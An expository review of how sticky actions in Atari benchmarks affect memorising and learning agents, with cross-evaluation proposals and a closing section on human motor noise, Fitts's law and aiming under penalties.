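An agent that acts once every three seconds is not winning through quick reactions, but the games were still deterministic, so it could memorise a sequence of actions. At this pace a five-minute game takes only 100 decisions, which makes a good sequence shorter and easier to find. Limiting how often an agent acts therefore does not stop it memorising, and may even make memorising easier. Machado and colleagues cite this work as showing that agents can exploit determinism.

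### How the Brute works

The Brute, the memorising agent that Machado and colleagues tested, treats each history (the complete record of actions, screens and rewards since the game began) as a separate state. It therefore does not generalise, even between two games that reach the same screen by different inputs. Most learning agents try to apply what they learn on one screen to similar screens.

The Brute stores every history it has visited in a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each action leads from one history to a longer one. Because the game is deterministic and always starts the same way, the Brute needs to try an action only once from a given history to learn its result.

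When a game ends, the Brute works backwards from the last history to the root and updates the value of each action it took:

q(h, a) = r + max_b q(h′, b)

Here h is the history, a the action, r the reward it produced and h′ the history that followed. The maximum is over the next actions b, and any action the Brute has not yet tried counts as minus infinity. The value of an action is therefore the highest total reward the Brute has collected after taking it. In a deterministic game, the Brute can always collect that total again by repeating the same inputs, so the value is a guaranteed minimum.

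In the next game, the Brute chooses the action with the highest value at each step, so it replays its best game so far, except that it occasionally takes a random action. If this leads to a history it has never visited, every available action has a value of minus infinity. The Brute breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly from there to the end. Suppose its best game scored 500 points, and a random action halfway through leads to a score of 520. The update carries the new total back to the root, and the next game follows the new path.

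The Brute becomes less likely to take a random action at a given history as it visits that history more often. Machado and colleagues give two formulas for this probability that differ by a factor of about ten. After 1,000 visits, one gives 0.7% and the other 0.07%. At 12 decisions a second, the Brute would deviate about every 12 seconds at the first rate and about every two minutes at the second, so the choice of formula affects how much of a good path it replays before trying something new.

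This narrow search works because single actions have little effect in most Atari games, so a slightly altered version of a good playthrough is usually still good. A more exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a program for Frogger that copied the game at every frame to try each of five actions. Raising the score to 9, which meant advancing one step further into the river, took at least 1,320 more simulated steps and 23 minutes. The search for a score of 10 ran out of memory. The Brute uses a different technique, although *Frog Soup* equates the two. The Brute restarts the game each time instead of copying it, and concentrates on variations of its best path.

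### The five-game test

According to Machado and colleagues, a 2015 paper by Bellemare and others reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues used a different procedure and only five games. They trained the Brute, Sarsa(λ) and DQN for 50 million frames each, or nearly ten days of continuous play, with a frame skip of five, and averaged the scores over the last 100 games played in training. They ran the Brute and Sarsa(λ) 24 times in each condition, and DQN five times because it needed more computation.

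| Game | Brute, no stickiness | Brute, 0.25 | Sarsa(λ), no stickiness | Sarsa(λ), 0.25 | DQN, no stickiness | DQN, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

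Without stickiness, the Brute came first in Asterix and Space Invaders and last in the other three games. Its failure in Freeway is surprising because pressing Up throughout works well there. However, the game gives no points until the player has crossed the whole road, and random play rarely gets that far, so the Brute had almost no rewards from which to learn this strategy.

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix, 90% in Space Invaders and 62% in Beam Rider. Its scores of 308 in Asterix and 81 in Seaquest were about half those Bellemare and colleagues had got by holding one action for a whole game.

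The Brute got these low scores after training from scratch with sticky actions, using a version of the algorithm that estimates how likely each outcome is. With a frame skip of five, a new action can take effect on any of the five frames or not at all, so the same choice from the same history can have up to six results. The tree therefore branches much faster, and each branch gets fewer visits. A path that began as random play changes its action at almost every decision, so there is only about a 4% chance that all its actions take effect on time for even one second. Unless the delays make no visible difference, the Brute soon reaches a history it has never seen and plays at random. The test therefore shows that the Brute's method of learning fails under noise, whereas the agent that failed in Hausknecht and Stone's experiment had already learned.

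### What DQN's scores leave open

DQN's scores barely changed in four of the five games and fell by 11% in Asterix. Each agent played only under the condition it had trained in, so these scores cannot show whether DQN plays the same way with and without sticky actions. If DQN had learned to fire earlier in Space Invaders or to keep further from the enemies in Seaquest, without losing many points, the table would look the same.

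Two features of the set-up also made a large fall unlikely. DQN chose an action only every five frames, so the average delay from stickiness was only about 7% of the time between decisions. The condition without stickiness also had some noise, because both agents kept exploring in the games that Machado and colleagues scored. After an initial period of heavier exploration, DQN took a random action on 1% of its decisions, roughly once every eight seconds, and Sarsa(λ) explored at the same rate. Even without stickiness, therefore, both agents resembled randomized-NEAT more than memorizing-NEAT, and the table cannot show how well they would have done if free to exploit a strictly deterministic game.

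Watching an agent play can reveal behaviour that its score does not show. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) tested agents in altered Atari games, including a version of Bank Heist that hid the city blocks in 75% of frames. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a predictive model of the game, averaged 850 points in this version and 562 in the normal game, although the results varied widely between runs. It avoided most of the difficulty by waiting near the city gates and moving from city to city to rob nearby banks, so its higher score does not show that it was robust to missing information. STORM, another agent of the same type, explored the cities more widely, and its score fell from 1,016 to 43.

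### Do sticky actions make games harder?

Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions not to harm algorithms that do not rely on determinism, while Hausknecht and Stone expected any imposed randomness to do some harm. The two positions are closer than they appear, since Hausknecht is an author of both papers and Machado and colleagues also write that noise during play reduces an agent's control and so its performance. They claim only that sticky actions minimise this effect.

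Sarsa(λ)'s scores in Machado and colleagues' own table are the main evidence against the stronger claim, that stickiness hurts only agents that rely on determinism. Sarsa(λ) scored lower with stickiness in all five games. Its scores fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, which is too much to be chance variation between 24 runs. Machado and colleagues nevertheless describe the Brute as the only algorithm that stickiness affected substantially. Testing the claim properly would require some measure of reliance other than the loss itself. If every loss counted as proof that an agent relied on determinism at least a little, no result could contradict the claim.

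In later comparisons, sticky actions mostly lowered scores by a moderate amount. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, a software package for reinforcement learning research, ran DQN and its successor Rainbow with and without sticky actions, and reported the results only as graphs. Sticky actions typically lowered scores, though Rainbow seemed to improve in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without them. In a separate comparison on Seaquest, the ranking of four algorithms changed when the researchers switched from each algorithm's published settings to a common set with sticky actions. The common set also changed how the agents explored and what counted as the end of a game, so sticky actions may not be the cause.

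*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest comparison. Its agent, MEME, trained on and played 57 games with sticky actions in one set of runs and without them in another. In the scores below, random play is 0 and the human benchmark is 100.

| Result for MEME | Without sticky actions | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score after 1 billion frames | 4,087 | 3,463 |
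| Median score after 1 billion frames | 1,185 | 1,074 |
| 5th percentile after 1 billion frames | 119 | 119 |
| Frames needed to pass the human benchmark in all games | 390 million | 505 million |

MEME's mean score fell by 15% and its median by 9%. It still passed the human benchmark in all 57 games, but needed 29% more experience to do so. Its scores in its weakest games hardly changed.

Kapturowski and colleagues attribute the lower mean to corrupted training data. MEME rewards itself for reaching new situations, which it identifies using a network trained to infer the agent's action between one screen and the next. With sticky actions, the environment sometimes repeats the previous action while the agent records the new one, so the network learns from false labels. They expect the gap would be much smaller without this corruption, but they did not test this. Hausknecht and Stone had foreseen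 the difficulty when they asked whether the ALE should report overridden actions to the agent. Doing so would complicate the software, but otherwise the agent would lack information it might need.

The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. With MEME's frame skip of four, stickiness very rarely cancels an action completely, so most false labels are wrong for only the first frame or two. The same delays also reduce the agent's control, which could lower its scores even if every label were correct. A researcher could separate the two causes by running MEME with the same stickiness and giving it the actions the game actually carried out.

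More recent comparisons are smaller. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) graphs results with and without sticky actions on five games, but the results without them come from a single run. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a stickiness of 0.25 lowered the scores of every agent it tested in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, but the pattern of differences between agents stayed the same. Other recent work, such as *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), uses sticky actions throughout and so has no noise-free scores to compare.

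Uniformly random actions lower scores much more. Barsainyan and colleagues replaced 30% of the agent's actions with random ones during both training and testing. In Breakout, DreamerV3's average dropped from 60.7 to 8.7, and STORM's from 24.2 to 9.2. In Boxing, where a player can retreat and recover from a mistake, DreamerV3 fell from 84 to 39 and STORM from 86 to 29. Their paper presents sticky actions as an example of this type of noise, but its formula for them describes uniformly random replacement. The results are therefore little evidence of the effect of repeating actions with probability 0.25.

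On balance, the evidence favours Hausknecht and Stone, with two qualifications. Noise can leave a policy's score unchanged, as with pressing Up throughout in Freeway, and it can even help an agent that is still learning, because it may push the agent out of a poor habit. The goal that Machado and colleagues set is therefore too strict. Sticky actions do meet Hausknecht and Stone's looser criterion from 2015, since they remove most of a memorising agent's score and usually much less of other agents' scores.

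How much an agent loses under sticky actions depends on what it has learned as well as on the game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) scored the same trained agents with and without stickiness. In Breakout, stickiness lowered the score of C51, a relative of DQN, from 379 to 35, and that of PPO, another standard learning algorithm, from 290 to 148. Another PPO agent, which saw only the outlines of objects sorted by type, fell from 380 to 371. In Ms. Pac-Man, PPO scored about 3,170 either way, and in Frostbite it rose from 47 to 296. None of these agents was designed to memorise input sequences, yet C51 lost about as large a share of its score in Breakout as the Brute did in Space Invaders.

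## What agents learn when they are trained under noise

The agents whose scores collapsed in Breakout had been trained without sticky actions. Noise during training can change what an agent learns in three ways. It can change which strategy has the highest average score. It can discourage brittle strategies, which work only if every input arrives on time, in favour of sturdier ones that score about as well without noise. It can also make it harder for the agent to work out which actions led to a reward, so that it may settle on a worse strategy than it could have found.

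Researchers cannot distinguish between these effects from a single score, but they often can through cross-evaluation. They test one agent trained with noise and one trained without it, each in both the noisy game and the noise-free game. The table shows how the agent trained with noise should compare with the other agent in each test.

| Effect of the training noise | Score when tested with noise | Score when tested without noise |
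|---|---|---|
| Moves the optimum | Higher | Lower |
| Discourages brittle solutions | Higher | Similar or higher |
| Obstructs learning | Lower | Lower |

If an agent trained with noise scores lower under that noise than an agent trained without it, the first agent must have learned badly, since it could have scored more with the second agent's policy. If the first agent scores higher in the noise-free game, then noise-free training stopped short of the best policy and noise somehow helped. A change in the best policy cannot explain the higher score, because the second agent was training for exactly that score. Noise can also change the best policy and affect learning at the same time, for example when an agent finds a route that suits the noise but learns to follow it poorly.

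### Memorising a maze

Sticky actions defeat the Brute, which memorises inputs, but an agent can also memorise the game world. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested whether sticky actions prevent or expose this second kind of memorisation. Agents moved around small mazes containing two objects worth one point each, two worth minus one point each, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the game. The highest possible score was 2.1. An agent had 200 steps and lost a point if it ran out of time. It also lost 0.01 each time it walked into a wall, but other moves carried no penalty.

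To measure memorisation, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability of up to 50%. Each level kept the same flips every time an agent played it. At 50%, an object's appearance does not predict its reward, so an agent can score well only by remembering each level separately. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on new levels with normal rewards. The scores below are for the simplest maze, an open room, without sticky actions. Each is the average of the best three of 20 training runs.

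| Training levels | Normal rewards, training levels | Normal rewards, new levels | Random rewards, training levels | Random rewards, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

On 1,000 levels with random rewards, the agents scored almost the maximum from memory alone. Even with normal rewards, an agent trained on only ten levels performed very poorly on new ones.

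Zhang and colleagues then trained agents at a stickiness of 0.25. In the open room, the agents did slightly better on new levels but still learned the random rewards almost perfectly. In a larger room with obstacles, combining stickiness with random starting positions made large numbers of random levels somewhat harder to memorise, but far from impossible. In mazes with tunnels, the same combination barely changed the training scores.

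Next, the researchers trained agents without stickiness and added it only in testing, on levels the agents already knew. Scores stayed high, even for agents that failed on new levels. An agent that had memorized ten mazes would therefore score about as well on this test as one that could solve any maze.

One agent trained on ten levels collected everything worth having on a familiar level in 32 moves. With sticky actions, it took 46 moves and lost only a few hundredths of a point. When it tried to go right and the environment repeated its previous move upwards, it stepped back down and tried again. On a new level, it picked up one nearby object and then stayed in its starting corner until time ran out. It also got stuck on the familiar level when it started from a different square. An agent trained on 10,000 levels lost a whole point on the familiar level because a repeat pushed it into a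 harmful object. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked these episodes as illustrations, but the average scores follow the same pattern.

An agent that has memorised a sequence ties each action to a moment, so one late input puts every later action out of place, whereas an agent that has memorised a level ties each action to a position. The open room has at most 81 squares and four objects that may or may not still be there, so there are at most 81 × 2⁴ = 1,296 situations before the agent takes the key. A repeated move only takes the agent from one of these situations to another, usually on the next square, where it can also have learned a response. It will often have visited that square in training even without sticky actions, because these agents choose their moves partly at random. The policy is closed-loop, but it works only on levels the agent has already seen.

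In these mazes, an agent could undo most wrong steps and had plenty of time. The same agent might fail in a game where one late move is fatal. Zhang and colleagues' main version of stickiness was also milder than the ALE's, because it repeated the last requested action, as Hausknecht and Stone had proposed. Even at a stickiness of 0.99, which is nearly a constant one-step delay, the agent trained on ten levels could still complete the familiar maze. With the ALE's rule, every agent failed at 0.99 because the environment almost always kept repeating the initial "stay". Neither rule distinguished the agents that had memorised their levels from those that could solve new ones.

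Varied training levels did far more than noise to produce general skill. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar benefit from varied training in simulated control tasks with partly randomised rewards. Agents trained from a single starting state memorised the random rewards, while those trained from 100 mostly learned the true reward unless the researchers randomised all the rewards.

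People also memorise levels. Zhang and colleagues compare this to muscle memory, which lets people act quickly in familiar conditions but breaks down when conditions change. A rule meant to hold agents to human precision need not forbid memorisation, but passing a test with sticky actions is not evidence that an agent understands a game in general.

### Breakout with frozen visual layers

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Scott Norton, comes closer to a cross-evaluation. Most Atari agents use a neural network whose first layers learn to pick out useful features of the screen. Norton gave those layers random values and froze them, so only the later layers could learn, using whatever features the random values provided.

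Norton tested the Breakout agents over 100 games in each condition:

| Agent | Stickiness in training | Score at 0 | Score at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers, first set | 0 | 221 | 130 |
| Frozen layers, second set | 0 | 350.6 | 25.6 |
| Frozen layers, third set | 0 | 302.8 | 26.1 |
| Frozen layers, second set, three further runs | Rising from 0 to 0.25 | Not reported | 49, 53 and 63 |
| Ordinary network | 0.25 | 388 | 298 |

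Two of the three agents trained without noise lost over 90% of their score, and the other lost 41%. These losses are execution costs.

With the second set of frozen layers, the agent trained without noise lost 325 points when it played the noisy game. Agents that used the same layers but trained under gradually increasing stickiness scored 23 to 37 points more than it did in that game. Relearning therefore recovered only roughly 7% to 11% of the loss, even though the runs with increasing stickiness were about two to four times as long.

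A moved optimum cannot explain most of the remaining loss, because the ordinary network scored 298 at the same stickiness. Either the frozen layers lacked the features needed to play that well under noise, or the agents failed to learn how to use them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The result from the first set of frozen layers adds to the doubt, because the agent using them scored 130 under noise without having trained with it, twice as much as any frozen agent that had trained with noise. However, that agent had different random features, and Norton regards its result as lucky.

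Norton reports that training at a fixed stickiness of 0.25 did not work for Breakout agents with frozen layers, and one set stalled at about 3 points. The agents learned when Norton raised the stickiness only as their score improved, which suggests that full noise from the start had kept them from learning. But the two methods ran in different software. The fixed-stickiness run used a program that collects experience in parallel, which produces slightly out-of-date data, and Norton elsewhere says this data is why frozen agents failed to learn Breakout. A fair comparison would run both noise schedules in the same program.

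The results for Pong are also mixed. About three in 20 frozen agents passed an early screening test under gradually increasing noise, and none of 15 passed under fixed noise in the other program. Yet one long run with noise fixed at 0.25 scored 17.8 out of a possible 21 points, so constant noise does not always prevent learning. The Breakout results come from three sets of frozen layers, three noisy runs that share one of those sets, and a single ordinary network, so the figures describe particular agents better than the effect of noise in general.

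Go-Explore, a method in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), also avoids the difficulty of learning under noise from the start. It first searches the deterministic game for a high-scoring trajectory, then trains an agent under sticky actions with that trajectory as a guide. The trained agent scored more than the trajectory in seven of 11 games, but in Gravitar the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

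An exploit can be more fragile than an ordinary trajectory. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved an agent that found a bug in Q\*bert. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the bug let the agent collect huge numbers of points by finishing the first level in a particular sequence. The agent averaged 263,242 points over 30 games with random starts, with a standard deviation of 433,050, so it evidently missed the bug from many starting points even without sticky actions.

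### When noise helps

In Zhang and colleagues' mazes with random rewards, there was no general rule to learn, so adding noise could not have helped agents learn one. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that does have general rules. A character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right, and a program can generate any number of levels. After training on 500 levels, one agent solved 99% of them but only 80% of new ones.

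Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of an agent's actions with random ones during training, and the agent did better on new levels. It improved more than with any of four standard methods against overfitting (learning details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones). Because learning was slower, the researchers doubled the training to 512 million steps. At least one of the other methods, a penalty on large network weights, was given only half as much training, so the comparison is not entirely even.

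The CoinRun result fits the second effect, in which noise discourages brittle solutions. A random jump puts the character somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, so a plan that depends on one exact path through a familiar level becomes less useful. Unreliable controls may not be essential, though, because rewarding the agent for choosing more varied actions helped about as much. This suggests that the benefit comes from seeing a wider range of situations.

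These were uniformly random actions, which disturb an agent much more than sticky actions do. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) also tested sticky actions, in a synthetic environment, and reports better test performance with both kinds of noise. This is some evidence that sticky actions can have the same benefit, although a synthetic task is a poor guide to how large it would be in an Atari game.

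Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, used harsher interference. They trained an agent together with an adversary, a second network that learns to choose the most damaging actions. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the other, the simulated robot always carries out a blend of the two, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. The researchers chose an α of 0.1 after trying several values on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

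In most tasks, agents trained by either method did better than agents trained without an adversary, even when nothing disturbed them in testing. A change in which policy is optimal cannot explain the higher undisturbed scores, so the noise must have helped the agents learn, either by steering them away from brittle solutions or by making them explore more. Results on Hopper give some evidence for exploration, because the replacement version beat the ordinary agent there even when the researchers removed all other exploration noise.

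Tessler and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the interference itself. They let agents practise without the adversary but updated their policies as if it might act. For an adversary that blends its actions with the agent's, agents kept most of the benefit, so it came mainly from the training objective. For an adversary that replaces the agent's actions, agents improved only if it also interfered during practice. Replacement is closer to sticky actions than blending is, although sticky actions repeat at random and the adversary's actions are chosen to do harm.

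The replacement method did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn the task, which would be a case of obstructed learning. They also point out that they chose the settings on Hopper, so those settings may not have suited the pendulum. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

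A later theoretical paper, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), gives an algorithm for the same replacement problem and proves that the amount of experience it needs grows at essentially the lowest rate possible for any algorithm. In problems small enough for the theory to apply, occasional hostile actions therefore need not make learning impractically slow.

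### When noise gets in the way

The clearest examples of obstructed learning involve noise in what the agent observes. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Glossop and others of agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. Agents trained with noisy observations did worse than agents trained without noise at every noise level tested. This matches the last row of the cross-evaluation table.

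Action noise should be easier to learn under, because it leaves the agent's view of the game intact. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. If the environment replaces a with action ã with probability ρ(ã | a), the game becomes an ordinary noisy game with the probabilities:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ ρ(ã | a) P(s′ | s, ã)

The sum runs over all actions ã. The agent can learn these new probabilities as if they were the rules of the game. Sticky actions need one more piece of information, because the result also depends on A, the action the environment last carried out:

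P′(s′ | s, A, a) = (1 − ς) P(s′ | s, a) + ς P(s′ | s, A)

An agent that sees only the screen has to infer A. It often can, for example when a character is visibly moving left, but sticky actions still hide a little information as well as disturbing the controls.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained three simulated robots with different amounts of observation noise and action noise. In the two harder tasks, even mild observation noise severely reduced scores, whereas action noise had a noticeable effect only at higher levels. The researchers warn that the two noise scales are not directly comparable.

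They also tested a possible reason for the losses. Neural networks can become less able to learn as training goes on, partly because they adapt too closely to their earliest experience. Resetting the network every 200,000 steps while keeping the stored experience counteracts this. Under observation noise, the resets raised scores in the two harder tasks, and they helped more as the noise increased. Because the resets did not change the task or its best attainable score, the improvement must have come from better learning, so part of the original loss was due to impaired learning. The resets also helped under action noise, but their advantage did not grow with the noise, so the experiment does not show that noisy actions were what had damaged learning.

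Bordne and Biedenkapp describe more direct evidence from Atari, a 2024 study by Farebrother and others that compared two ways of training an agent to predict its future score, with and without the benchmark's default action noise. One method predicts a single number, and the other spreads probability over a range of possible values. The second method outperformed the first only when there was noise, which Farebrother and others attribute to its being less likely to overfit to noisy results. Both methods faced the same game with the same best policy, so the noise must have made learning harder for at least the single-number method. A lower score after training with sticky actions may therefore depend partly on the learning algorithm, and a better algorithm could recover some of the lost score.

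In easy tasks, training with noise can do little harm. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) describes control networks that were trained with different amounts of noise in their control signals and then tested without it. All came close to the best possible performance, but those trained without noise learned faster and were slightly more accurate. The networks learned by supervised training, not by the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Because they were not tested with noise, the result is also consistent with noise changing which behavior is best, and the networks trained with noise might have coped with it better.

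How a researcher introduces noise can matter as much as the amount. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained language models to complete tasks with software tools while disturbances affected their environment. The method mixed clean and noisy practice and gradually made the noise harder to handle. Of the changes to this noise scheme, adding noise to every practice run reduced performance the most. This agrees with Norton's experience of gradual stickiness in Breakout, although the tasks and the noise have little in common.

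### Comparing what agents do

Most of these experiments report only scores, so they cannot show whether an agent took another route, changed actions less often or accepted less risk. Zhang and colleagues trace individual paths, but only for agents trained without sticky actions. *Learning to Act under Noise* compares tool use, reply length and amount of reasoning, but a language model's choice of tools is very different from the timing of a joystick movement.

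Norton measures strategy indirectly, by counting the units in one layer of the network that are active during play. According to the paper's summary, Pong agents with frozen layers used one to three of 64 units without noise and five to 11 under gradually increasing stickiness. Norton concludes that sticky actions make the task more complex, but the detailed results do not support such a clear difference. Five agents trained without noise used between three and eight units, and several trained at a fixed stickiness of 0.25 used only one to three. Even a reliable increase would not show how the agents' play changed.

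A full cross-evaluation would settle much of this. Two groups of agents would train with the same algorithm for the same number of frames, one at a stickiness of 0 and the other at 0.25. Each group would then play at both settings with exploration switched off. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) provides a notation for such experiments, with a subscript for the change made in training and a superscript for the change made in testing. Each group would need many independent training runs, because Norton's agents trained without noise scored anywhere from 26 to 130 under the same stickiness.

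A researcher should compare both groups' behaviour in the same environment. Under sticky actions, even an unchanged policy follows a different path, because repeated actions alter its course. In the noise-free game, any consistent difference in route must come from the policies. With the ALE's saved states, a researcher could also place both groups in the same few thousand situations and record what each agent chooses. Useful measures would include distance from hazards, changes of action per minute, lives lost, and how many frames before the last safe moment an agent presses a button.

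Two more groups of agents would help to show whether noise changes which route is best or makes the best route harder to learn. The first group would train without noise, then with it. If these agents abandon their old route and score higher under noise, the best route has probably changed. If they keep the old route and still beat agents that trained with noise throughout, the noise probably obstructed learning. The second group would train with noise, then without it. Agents that switch to the precise route once the noise is gone had avoided it only because of the noise, but those that never switch may have failed to discover it.

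Results from Atari games are hard to interpret because nobody knows the best policy at each level of stickiness. A purpose-built game level could solve this problem by offering the choice from the earlier example, between a precise route with ten one-frame inputs and a safe route. The better route there changes from precise to safe at a stickiness of about 0.149, so agents trained at several stickiness values on either side should switch routes close to that point. Agents that still take the precise route at 0.25 have not learned to allow for the noise, and agents that already take the safe route at 0.05 are giving up points.

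## Human motor noise and the strategies people adopt

People's movements always vary slightly in position and timing, even when they try to repeat them exactly. Researchers call this variation motor noise. They cannot remove it and retrain a person without it, as they can with a game agent, so they instead add noise to people's movements, change the penalty for missing, or simulate a body whose noise they control. These methods let them test whether noise changes what people try to do, and whether an agent with similar noise learns to move as people do.

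### Noise that grows with effort

Some motor noise is signal-dependent, meaning that it grows with the size of the command to the muscles, so a hard push is less predictable than a gentle one. Harris and Wolpert (1998) proposed in *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning* that people move in the way that minimises the resulting scatter in where the hand or eye ends up.

A simplified calculation shows why this favours slow, even movements. Suppose a hand covers a distance D in n equal steps, and the random error in each step has a standard deviation of c times the step's length. The variances add up, so the variance of the final position is:

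n × (cD/n)² = c²D²/n

With c = 0.2, a 30 cm reach ends with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm if it takes 25 steps and 0.6 cm if it takes 100. For a given number of steps, equal steps give the smallest total variance, because the variance of each step grows with the square of its length. A real arm also has to start and finish at rest, and abrupt changes of speed need stronger commands, which are noisier. The least noisy movement therefore speeds up and slows down gradually, as people's arm and eye movements do.

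In this theory, noise is the only reason to prefer one movement to another. Without noise, every path that ends on the target has zero scatter, so all are equally good. The match with human movement does not prove the theory, because other theories also predict smooth movements, such as the theory that people minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

Moving more slowly does not always improve accuracy, because there is also constant noise, which is the same whatever the command and builds up over time. If it adds a variance of s² per step, the total variance becomes c²D²/n + ns², which is smallest when n = cD/s. With s = 0.1 cm, the 30 cm reach is most accurate at 60 steps and becomes less accurate if it takes longer. In *Saccadic Eye Movements Minimize the Consequences of Motor Noise*, van Beers (2008) uses constant noise to explain why the eyes do not move slowly towards their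 targets, and finds that the durations of rapid eye movements minimise the scatter from both kinds of noise. People have no voluntary control over these durations, so this is a strategy only in a loose sense.

### Fitts's law

Fitts's law gives the time MT that a person needs to reach a target of width W at distance D:

MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the task, and the logarithm is the index of difficulty, measured in bits. A target 10 cm wide at a distance of 30 cm has a difficulty of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one 2 cm wide at the same distance has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, the reaches take 0.4 and 0.7 seconds.

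Signal-dependent noise explains why the smaller target takes longer, because hitting it requires less scatter and therefore weaker, slower motor commands. In *Explanation of Fitts' law in Reaching Movement based on Human Arm Dynamics*, Takeda, Sato and colleagues (2019) modeled a jointed arm with this kind of noise, and the model's errors closely matched those of people reaching under time limits. In the model, duration is inversely proportional to error, so halving the error doubles the time, whereas under Fitts's law, halving the width of a small target adds a roughly fixed amount of time. The two curves can therefore agree only over a limited range, and Takeda and colleagues describe their model as nearly consistent with the law.

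Fitts's law can also arise without noise, so an agent that obeys it need not have noisy movements. Suppose a person closes half of the remaining gap with each correction, and every correction takes the same time. Getting from 30 cm away to within 1 cm of the centre takes five corrections, and getting within 5 cm takes three. The time grows with the logarithm of D/W although nothing in the movement is random. Crossman and Goodeve derived Fitts's law from assumptions of this kind, as Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity*.

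Fitts's law describes how movement time increases with the accuracy required, but a person still has to decide how much speed to give up for accuracy. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, rewarded people for hitting a target whose value fell steadily to zero, at one of two rates. People who moved too fast would often miss, while moving too slowly left little reward for a hit. Of 16 people, 13 performed about as well as their own trade-off between speed and accuracy allowed.

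### Aiming away from a penalty

*Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* describes an early experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy. People reached quickly to touch a screen showing a green circle partly overlapped by a red one. Touching green earned a reward, touching red brought a penalty, and touching anywhere else did neither. Someone with perfect control could aim anywhere in the clear part of the green circle, but real people's touches scatter, so they do better to aim towards the side away from the red. The best distance depends on how widely each person's touches scatter. People shifted their aim this way, and they aimed close to where they would earn the most given their own scatter.

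Natural scatter is always present in such a task, so researchers have to change it to show that it causes the shift. Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010), in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, did this by using a reflex. When the background of a screen moves sideways, a hand reaching towards the screen drifts the same way. In one session, once the hand was halfway to the target and it was too late for the person to correct, the background moved left, moved right or stayed still at random. In the other session, it never moved.

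The drift multiplied the sideways variance by 2.5 to 3.8 in eight of the nine people, and all eight aimed further from the penalty circle than they had without it. The ninth person's hand did not respond to the moving background, and that person's aim was the same in both sessions. Seeing the background move was evidently not enough to make people more cautious. Natural noise remained in the control session, but this is still good evidence that noise changes strategy.

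The eight people's new aims were not quite the best ones. The drift added scatter only from side to side, yet they shifted their aim just as far away from a penalty above or below the target as from one beside it. They had learned the size of their errors but not the direction.

People can also allow for noise when choosing a path, as the drunken spider does. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles* (Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney, 2012), people earned money for touching a target and lost money for hitting an unseen obstacle on the way. Their movements agreed well with those of an ideal planner with the same noise.

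People do worse when the payoff drops suddenly. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015), in *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*, asked people to press a button about 2.3 seconds after a signal. In one condition, a press earned more the closer it came to the target time, up to 100 points, but a press even slightly after that time earned nothing. If presses scatter normally around the intended time with a standard deviation of σ milliseconds, the best plan is to aim zσ milliseconds early, where z is the solution of:

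Φ(z)/φ(z) = 2300/σ

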